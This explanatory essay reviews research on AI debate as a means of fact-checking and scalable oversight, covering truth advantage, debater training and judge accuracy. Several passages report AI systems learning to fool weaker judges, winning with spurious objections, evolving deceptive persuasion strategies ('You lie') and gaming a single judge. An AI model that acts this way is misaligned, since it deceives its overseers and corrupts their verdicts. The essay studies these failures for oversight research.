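In 2025, researchers built several fact-checking systems that use debate. *Debating Truth* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) starts from a mistake by a system in which a single model reads the evidence. The system rejected the claim that 52% of Nigeria's population lives in urban areas, citing a figure of 36% from 2008, even though its search had also found a more recent source that gave 52%. Both pages were genuine, but the 2008 figure was out of date.

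In the system that He and colleagues designed, one debater supports a claim and another attacks it, using the same evidence. A moderator decides when to stop and rules that the evidence supports the claim, refutes it, is conflicting or is insufficient. They tested the system on 500 real claims from fact-checking organisations. In different tests, they gave it the evidence that human fact-checkers had used, the results of an automatic search, or no evidence.

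| System | Fact-checkers' evidence | Evidence from a search | No evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single model, trained on verdicts | 80.4% | 70.2% | 57.6% |
| Debate with a trained moderator | 83.4% | 72.0% | 65.0% |
| Single GPT-4o, no extra training | 64.2% | 52.2% | 34.4% |
| Two copies of GPT-4o cooperating | 75.2% | 57.0% | 40.6% |
| Debate with GPT-4o as moderator, no extra training | 75.8% | 57.4% | 41.6% |

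With the fact-checkers' evidence, debate scored 3.0 points higher than the trained single model, a difference of 15 claims out of 500. With search results, it scored 1.8 points higher, a difference of 9 claims. Replacing the fact-checkers' evidence with search results lowered the debate system's score by 11.4 points, so finding the right pages mattered far more than debating them.

The last two rows also give reason to doubt that opposition helps much. Two copies of GPT-4o that cooperated, without trying to find fault with each other, did almost as well as a debate. The debaters were a smaller model, GPT-4o-mini, so debate may have been at a slight disadvantage.

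Hearing two sides also made untrained moderators too cautious. Llama 3.1 wrongly labelled 26.2% of claims as having conflicting evidence when it moderated a debate, compared with 12.6% when it worked alone. Training on debates with known verdicts reduced the rate in debates to 1.5%. A moderator can thus learn when debaters' disagreement reflects a real conflict in the evidence, but this one learned from more than 3,000 claims that people had already checked.

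*Exploring Health Misinformation Detection with Multi-Agent Debate* (Chen, Tsai and Peng, 2025) describes a health-claim checker that uses debate only when the sources disagree. GPT-4o reads ten articles and records whether each supports the claim. It gives more weight to articles that have the parts of a scientific paper, such as an experimental set-up and a statement of limitations. The weighted balance runs from −1, if every article refutes the claim, to 1, if every article supports it. If the balance is 0.7 or more in either direction, the system follows the majority, and otherwise two agents debate the claim.

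This first stage settled 50% to 65% of the claims on three test sets. Adding debate for the rest raised the macro-F1 score from 74.3 to 82.4 on a set of everyday health claims and from 78.3 to 81.4 on consumer health questions. It lowered the score from 85.5 to 83.1 on claims that experts had written from medical abstracts. These scores are the best of three runs, and the sets contained 113 to 327 claims each.

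Some of the mistakes may arise because the system gives both sides the same number of articles before a debate. Suppose eight articles of equal weight support a claim and two refute it. The balance is 0.6, so the claim goes to debate, and each side receives two articles. The judge sees two articles on each side and never learns that the original split was eight to two, much like the judge who saw four heads and four tails.

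### A persuader with no opponent

When an AI argues without an opponent or a checker, nobody has to question its sources. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations, in which AI systems were more persuasive than professional canvassers and world championship debaters. The researchers attribute the advantage to the AI's ability to produce large amounts of information quickly. After coaching, experts could match an AI limited to human writing speed and length.

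These experiments measured persuasion, not whether people's beliefs became more accurate. A listener who hears fifteen facts in a minute can check very few of them. In a debate, the opponent can produce information just as fast and point out which of the fifteen are doubtful. Length limits, which most AI debate experiments already have, also reduce the advantage of presenting more information. Neither rebuttals nor length limits show the judge which debater's source is better.

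### Source ratings

A rating beside each source would give the judge a starting point, but the rating can be disputed. *Brand-as-Memory* (2026), a study of how AI models come to trust particular news outlets, compares that trust with Media Bias/Fact Check's ratings. It describes the ratings as contested and centred on the English-speaking world, and treats them as one professional standard, not as the truth about any outlet. A sceptic who distrusts health agencies would probably also distrust the people who rate them.

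Models aren't yet good substitutes for human raters. *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) describes a large test in which models told reliable sources from unreliable ones little better than chance, and relied about twice as much on a source's popularity as on its reliability. It also describes a study in which models preferred institutions to individuals and social media, but this preference reversed when a weak source's claim appeared several times.

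Ratings based on appearance are easy to exploit. The health checker gives higher scores to articles that have the sections of a scientific paper, and a fraudulent paper can have all of them. A good rating also covers a whole outlet, so a dishonest debater can look for the outlet's rare mistakes and outdated pages. Ratings would stop the worst sources from counting as much as the best, but the debaters would still have to argue about individual pages.

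### Tracing a claim to its origin

The judge can instead ask where a page's information came from, which matters most when several pages repeat one original. Suppose a judge begins undecided and thinks that a supporting page triples the odds that a claim is true. Three independent pages would raise her odds to 27 to 1, or 96%, but three pages that copied the same press release should raise them only to 3 to 1, or 75%. An opponent can reveal the copying in one sentence by showing that the wording matches. The judge could hardly notice the copying herself if she saw only short quotations.

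Debaters can also go back to the original source to settle a question that a secondary source leaves open. He and colleagues describe a case where the claim was that New Zealand's abortion law doesn't require medical care for babies born alive after an abortion. A single model accepted the claim because of an accurate report that lawmakers had rejected an amendment adding such a duty. In the debate, the side attacking the claim quoted the law itself, which already included the duty, and explained that lawmakers had rejected the amendment as redundant.

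*DRNOISE* (2026), a test for AI research agents, applies the same idea. It puts one false figure in an anonymous forum post, a trade publication's review or an official audit report, to compare how much agents trust each source. One of its instructions is that when a summary directly states an answer, agents should check it against the underlying records and follow the records if the two conflict. With such a rule, a debate can end when the judge looks up one record. The rule fails when the records are missing, private or false.

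### Questioning sources one at a time

A debater can also cross-examine the opponent's source by asking how its authors know what they claim. This can expose weaknesses that a judge would notice in one source alone but miss when comparing several. In *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026), six models reliably criticised a claim with made-up statistics when they reviewed it by itself. When the same claim appeared among four sources, they chose its source as the most credible 76% to 100% of the time, compared with 7% to 36% for a minimal version of the claim. Precise numbers made the source seem more credible to the models even when the numbers made no sense.

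This suggests having the judge, or a separate copy of it, examine each contested source on its own before the judge compares the two sides. Timing matters too. Becker and colleagues added a checker that listed unsupported claims just before the group voted. It changed between 2% and 25% of the answers but never raised accuracy, and it lowered accuracy for two models on the ethics questions. They point out that the members had stated their answers before they saw the list.

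Warning the models at the start that the extra information might be unreliable worked better. When every member had read a false passage, this one-sentence warning raised accuracy in eight of nine combinations of model and task, by up to 18 points when the group voted and up to 28 when the last speaker decided. When the passage was true or absent, the warning made no clear difference.

A general warning treats both sides alike, but in a debate each side will cast doubt on the other's sources. A dishonest debater can claim in one sentence that a drug company paid for the review of marrowleaf tea, and the honest debater may need a whole turn to show that it didn't. A judge who discounts every source that is attacked will end up with nothing to base a decision on. So a debater who attacks a source should have to support the accusation with evidence, under the same rules as for any other claim.

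## How the advantage changes as debaters become more persuasive

With checkable evidence, the debater defending the true answer usually beats an equally skilled opponent. But Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a way to train AI systems, and training pushes both debaters to become as persuasive as they can. If extra skill helps the dishonest debater more than the honest one, the honest debater's advantage will shrink as models improve.

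### Two ratings for each debater

Khan and colleagues measured debaters' skill with Elo ratings, which predict how often one player beats another from the difference between their ratings. If two debaters have ratings E₁ and E₂, the first should win with probability

1 / (1 + 10^((E₂ − E₁)/400))

A 100-point rating lead gives a predicted win rate of 1/(1 + 10^(−0.25)), or about 64%. A 400-point lead gives 91%. Only rating differences affect these predictions, so the researchers set one debater's rating to zero and chose the other ratings to best fit the observed results.

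A debater's separate ratings for the true and the false side work the same way. If its rating is 100 points higher when it is correct, the honest copy should win 64% of its debates against the lying copy, a truth advantage of 28 points. Three invented debaters show how skill and the truth advantage can come apart:

| Debater | Rating when correct | Rating when incorrect | Honest copy beats lying copy |
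|---|---|---|---|
| Beginner | 50 | −50 | 64% |
| Better talker | 150 | 50 | 64% |
| Better at finding evidence | 200 | 0 | 76% |

The better talker has gained 100 points on each side, so judges are no more accurate than before when it debates itself. The third debater has the same average rating but gained most of its points on the true side, so judges become more accurate. A difference in skill can also cancel the advantage of arguing for the truth. If the better talker lies and the beginner tells the truth, both have a rating of 50, and the judge is right half the time.

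### The tournament of 20 debaters

Khan and colleagues built 20 debaters from four 2023 language models: GPT-4-Turbo, GPT-3.5-Turbo and two versions of Claude. Some debaters used their first draft. Others wrote up to 32 drafts and used the one a judge-like model rated most convincing (a method called best-of-N), rewrote a draft after another copy of the model criticised it, or did both.

In each of the tournament's four rounds, debaters with similar records argued over 291 questions about hidden stories, with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge. The researchers calculated the ratings from the resulting 80 win rates, then had each debater argue against a copy of itself on 400 other questions.

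Debaters had higher ratings when they argued for the correct answer, and this gap was wider for debaters with higher overall ratings. Judges were more accurate on the new questions when the debaters were stronger. Stronger debaters also made Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5-Turbo more accurate judges, and GPT-4-Turbo was the most accurate of the three.

A debater's rating depended most on the choice of model. More drafts also helped, but for GPT-4-Turbo the gains stopped at about 16. Stronger debaters used more and longer verified quotations, while weaker ones invented quotations more often. In this setting, being more persuasive partly meant being better at finding genuine evidence, which should help the true side most.

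GPT-4-Turbo judged less accurately when a different model, GPT-4-Base, chose the debaters' drafts, and the link between debater skill and judge accuracy was weaker. Persuasive skill that suits one judge can thus be less effective with another.

In a smaller comparison, people judged debates by two weaker debaters, Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5, on 32 questions. Model judges rated GPT-4-Turbo with 16 drafts at 141, Claude 2.1 with four drafts at 79 and GPT-3.5 with 16 drafts at −60. People were less accurate after debates by either weaker model than in any of the GPT-4 experiments. But they did about equally well with Claude and GPT-3.5, although the two models' ratings were 139 points apart. Khan and colleagues conclude that people and models probably differ in what persuades them, so a model judge's rating is only a rough guide to a debater's effect on people.

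### Why better consultants made judges less accurate

Consultancy showed the opposite trend. As Khan and colleagues gave consultants more drafts to choose from, the model judge became less accurate, because the extra drafts helped false answers more than true ones.

Part of the change follows from arithmetic. Suppose a consultant argues for true and false answers equally often and convinces the judge 90% of the time. Even if it always succeeds with the true answer, it must succeed 80% of the time with the false one, so the judge can be right in at most 60% of cases. If the consultant always convinces her, she is right half the time. Debate has no such ceiling, because one debater's win is the other's loss. When two copies of a model debate, each wins half the time on average, however persuasive the model is.

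That explains why skill needn't hurt in a debate. Skill probably helps because both debaters can search the same text, but only one has decisive evidence to find. In Oda's story, suppose each draft arguing for the fine has a 10% chance of quoting the court letter. If the drafts are independent, there is an 81% chance that at least one of 16 will quote it, and the model choosing among them is likely to pick that one. The debater arguing for the storm can also write 16 drafts, but it has no such letter, so it can only describe the frown at the barometer more convincingly. The judge in a debate sees both improvements, but a judge who hears only a consultant arguing for the storm sees just the more convincing description.

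Best-of-N selection does help models argue for false answers. Khan and colleagues found that drafts for the false answer varied more in how convincing they were, so selection had more unconvincing drafts to discard. They also suggest that chat models already argue well for correct answers, which leaves optimisation more room to improve arguments for false ones. In consultancy, there is no opposing debater to offset that improvement.

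### A weaker trend on other tasks

In 2024, Kenton and colleagues ran a similar test with five debaters across eight text-only tasks. The debaters were Gemma 7B, GPT-3.5, Gemini Pro 1.0 and two versions of Gemini Pro 1.5, one that wrote a single draft and one that picked the best of four. Gemini Pro 1.5 judged 512 pairings.

Every debater had an advantage when arguing the true side, but whether that advantage grew with skill depended on the task. On the three tasks with a hidden article, it seemed to grow slightly as debaters improved, and stronger debaters made judges more accurate. On the five tasks without an article, the advantage showed no clear trend, and debaters differed little in their ratings or in how accurate their judges were.

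This fits the idea that the debaters' skill matters most when the judge depends on them for information, and less when she can see the whole problem and work it out herself.

Picking the best of four drafts raised Gemini's rating but didn't significantly raise its judges' accuracy, as with the better talker in the table. Kenton and colleagues call this a mildly negative sign, because picking the best of several drafts is meant to approximate the effect of training. The comparison with Khan and colleagues' results is limited because the debaters made only opening arguments, so neither could expose the other's mistakes, and because Gemini judges seemed to favour Gemini models over GPT-3.5.

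### Training debaters to win

Best-of-N picks among the arguments a model already writes, while training changes those arguments. Radhakrishnan's *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* describes an early attempt to train debaters. After each single-argument debate between copies of a Claude 2 model, training rewarded the winning argument in proportion to how strongly the model judge preferred it and penalised the losing one by the same amount. The debater was never told which answer was true.

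The debaters' ratings rose with training, and best-of-N raised them further. Radhakrishnan read about 30 debates without knowing which version of the model had written them, and thought it was getting better at finding evidence. But judges were not noticeably more accurate with higher-rated debaters. Accuracy did rise by almost five points over the training, but that figure averages over all the debaters, and the judge was also being trained on the correct answers, which probably explains the gain.

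Radhakrishnan also tested debaters of unequal strength. The gap in skill affected the judges' accuracy a lot, and the judge with the most training handled it best. He thinks the weak relationship between debaters' skill and accuracy probably reflects the limits of the models of the time.

#### Self-play with a fixed judge

Arnesen, Rein and Michael found a positive link a year later in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*. They kept the judge fixed while the debaters trained, so any gain had to come from the debaters. The debater was Llama 3 8B, a small open model, which first learned from transcripts of debates by people and by GPT-4. It then debated copies of itself:

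1. At each of its turns, the model wrote two alternative speeches.
2. Copies of the model continued the debate from each speech to the end.
3. The judge stated how confident it was in the model's side, and this became the score for the speech that led there.
4. Training made the model more likely to write the higher-scoring speech.

The researchers tuned the judge, GPT-4-Turbo, on the verdicts of human judges because the untuned version agreed with consultants 72% of the time, which would have made consultancy too easy to beat. They note that the model judge used by Khan and colleagues agreed with the strongest consultants more than 90% of the time.

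After training, the model won 82.5% of its debates against its earlier self. The judge's accuracy on 433 new questions rose by 4 percentage points, a small gain that is very unlikely to be due to chance. When the researchers trained the same model as a consultant, the judge accepted its answer 50% of the time, up from 36%, but was no more accurate.

Winning 82.5% of the time corresponds to an Elo lead of about 270 points. Near the average accuracy in this experiment, a rise of 4 percentage points widens the Elo gap between the true and false sides by only about 40 points. The conversion is rough because the study decided each win over two debates with the sides swapped, but most of the model's gain seems to have helped it whichever answer it was defending.

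The study also separated some of the reasons for debate's lead. The table shows the judge's accuracy, averaged over versions of each model from different stages of training.

| What the judge reads | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One consultant, who is right half the time | 68% |
| A consultant for each answer, judged separately and then averaged | 72% |
| A consultant for each answer, side by side | 75% |
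| Two debaters who have seen each other's opening arguments | 77% |

Most of debate's lead came from the judge hearing both sides and comparing them directly. The debaters' replies added little, as the equal results for one-turn and two-turn debates also suggest. But verdicts became more accurate as the debaters trained, and this didn't happen with two consultants shown side by side.

Training changed how the debater and the consultant argued in different ways. The trained debater quoted 96% more words from the story than before training. The consultant seemed to quote less, though that result was barely significant, and 98% of the quotations in its second speech repeated its first. The researchers then used GPT-4o, which had played no part in training, to judge both models. The debaters that had won most often with the original judge also won most often with GPT-4o (a correlation of 0.98),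 but the match was much looser for consultants (0.51). Arnesen and his co-authors suggest that the consultants had learned tricks that worked on one judge, while the opponent in a debate makes an empty or repetitive speech look bad.

### Evolving strategies for persuasion or for truth

*Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* tests whether rewarding debaters for helping the judge works better than rewarding them for winning. The researchers left the model unchanged and evolved its instructions for how to argue. They began with 35 short instructions in seven families, including rationality, authority, emotional appeal and deception. One deception instruction was simply "You lie". In each of 20 generations, they dropped the worse half of each family and had a model write new variants of the rest.

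The researchers compared two scoring methods and kept everything else the same. In the first, a strategy scored by winning debates. In the second, two opposing strategies scored together when the judge chose the true answer, so only this method required knowing the correct answers. The researchers used Qwen 2.5 models of three sizes and sets of 3 to 100 questions from QuALITY.

Strategies evolved for truth often did better on the questions used in evolution, but in ten of the twelve combinations of model and question set, they lost more accuracy on new questions than strategies evolved for persuasion. The persuasion strategies often did as well or better on the new questions. The effect was clearest with the smallest question sets, which are easy to overfit. With 100 questions and the middle-sized model, strategies evolved for truth had a slight edge.

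In one run, a strategy's rating and the judge's accuracy on new questions had a correlation of 0.89. That run had only ten questions, and the correlation includes a family of strategies that the researchers deliberately kept weak, which probably makes the link look stronger than it is among good debaters.

In a published run with 100 questions, strategies based on rational argument led for most of the 20 generations, but deceptive strategies overtook them in the last two. The researchers therefore warn against selecting for persuasion alone. Two generations are too few to show a trend, but a longer run could show whether honest argument leads only until deceptive strategies have had time to improve.

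### When debaters learn to exploit the judge

In a 2026 experiment, Kenton and colleagues trained a much stronger model, in the class of Gemini 2.5 Flash, on hard mathematics problems with no hidden text. One copy of the model solved a problem and another criticised the solution. A weaker judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, voted eight times on whether the answer was right. The solver's reward was the share of votes in its favour, and the critic got the rest.

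When the solver trained without a critic, it learned to fool the judge. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell, and the judge's verdicts became less accurate. With a critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer. The solver's best accuracy on new problems was 74.7% with a critic, 72.6% without one, and 77.3% when an automatic checker replaced the judge. Kenton and colleagues consider the stability more important than the two-point gain, because a developer without the correct answers wouldn't know when to stop training.

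The critic could also become too persuasive. In early runs without a word limit, its criticisms grew longer until it won on almost every problem, whether or not the solution was correct, so the truth advantage was close to zero. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this, but they also kept the critic from explaining complicated errors. Kenton and colleagues think debaters will probably learn to exploit the judge unless such rules restrain them.

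Wells and others (2026) saw a similar problem but did not solve it. According to Kenton and colleagues, their solver became more accurate on easier mathematics problems, but the critic learned to win with spurious objections. Carro and colleagues still list exploitation of judges as an open challenge for debate training.

A weaker judge began to fail sooner as the debaters became more persuasive, but adding a round in which the solver answered the critic made up for this. Rebuttals added little in most experiments with untrained debaters, so their main use may be to keep a critic from being rewarded for false objections during training.

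The gap between the judge and the debaters could still become too wide. Elasky and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Engels and others, which compared four oversight games at equal Elo gaps between the overseer and the system it oversees. Debate had the highest success rate, but success rates in all four games fell as the overseen system grew stronger.

### Do models trained for honesty lie badly?

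All the rating experiments used models trained as helpful chat assistants, and that training usually rewards honesty. Such a model might argue less forcefully for a false answer, which would make the truth seem easier to defend than it is. Khan and colleagues say it is unclear whether debate would suit deceptive models, and Kenton and colleagues made the same point in 2024.

In Khan and colleagues' experiments, debaters assigned the wrong answer sometimes conceded, especially after a critic had told them to fix an argument that couldn't be fixed. One small change to the consultants' instructions caused concessions on an extra 3% of questions. Because a model is more likely to concede when it can identify its answer as false, the researchers chose tempting wrong answers, told debaters not to concede, and gave both sides the same instructions.

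Concessions alone could produce a trend like the one in the tournament. Suppose a judge is right in 70% of the debates where both sides make a real effort, and always right when the liar concedes. Her accuracy is 73% if liars concede 10% of the time and 79% if they concede 30% of the time. If more capable models were more reluctant to lie and so conceded more often, judges would become more accurate without any change in how well evidence exposes lies.

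Two results count against the idea that concessions explain the trend. A debater that concedes whenever it has the false answer loses half its matches, so it ranks near the bottom. If concessions drove accuracy, judges should have been most accurate with the low-rated debaters, but they were least accurate with them. Accuracy also rose when the same model chose from more drafts, which makes it more persuasive without changing its honesty training.

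As a lone consultant, GPT-4-Turbo also convinced the model judge almost as often with false answers as with true ones. That judge tended to agree with any consultant, so this is only limited evidence that GPT-4-Turbo can lie effectively.

Training tests this more directly, because it rewards a convincing lie as much as a convincing truth. If truth had an advantage mainly because models are reluctant to lie, self-play should have reduced that advantage, but the judge in the self-play study became more accurate. However, the debater was a small model trained for only two rounds. In the 2026 mathematics experiment, Kenton and colleagues instructed the model to behave in a misaligned way, but the training rewards overcame the instruction. Accuracy rose both with and without a critic, though the critic led to a higher peak and a more reliable judge. Instructing a model to misbehave is still a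 poor substitute for testing one that hides its own goals.

Honesty training doesn't affect debates between people. The practised debaters in the New York study wanted to win whichever side they argued, and judges still chose the true answer 84% of the time, a truth advantage of 68 points. Honesty training therefore can't be the only source of the advantage, though it may well explain part of it for AI debaters.

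The obvious test is to repeat the tournament with versions of the same models that follow instructions but have not been trained to be honest. Khan and colleagues expected such models to debate better on datasets where ordinary models concede, and Kenton and colleagues recommended the experiment in 2024. Radhakrishnan proposed a harder test, which assumes that the debaters are already scheming against the people who oversee them. None of the rating or training studies described here ran either test. A fair test would also need harder questions, because short stories would give a determined liar little chance to build long arguments whose flaws no opponent can find.
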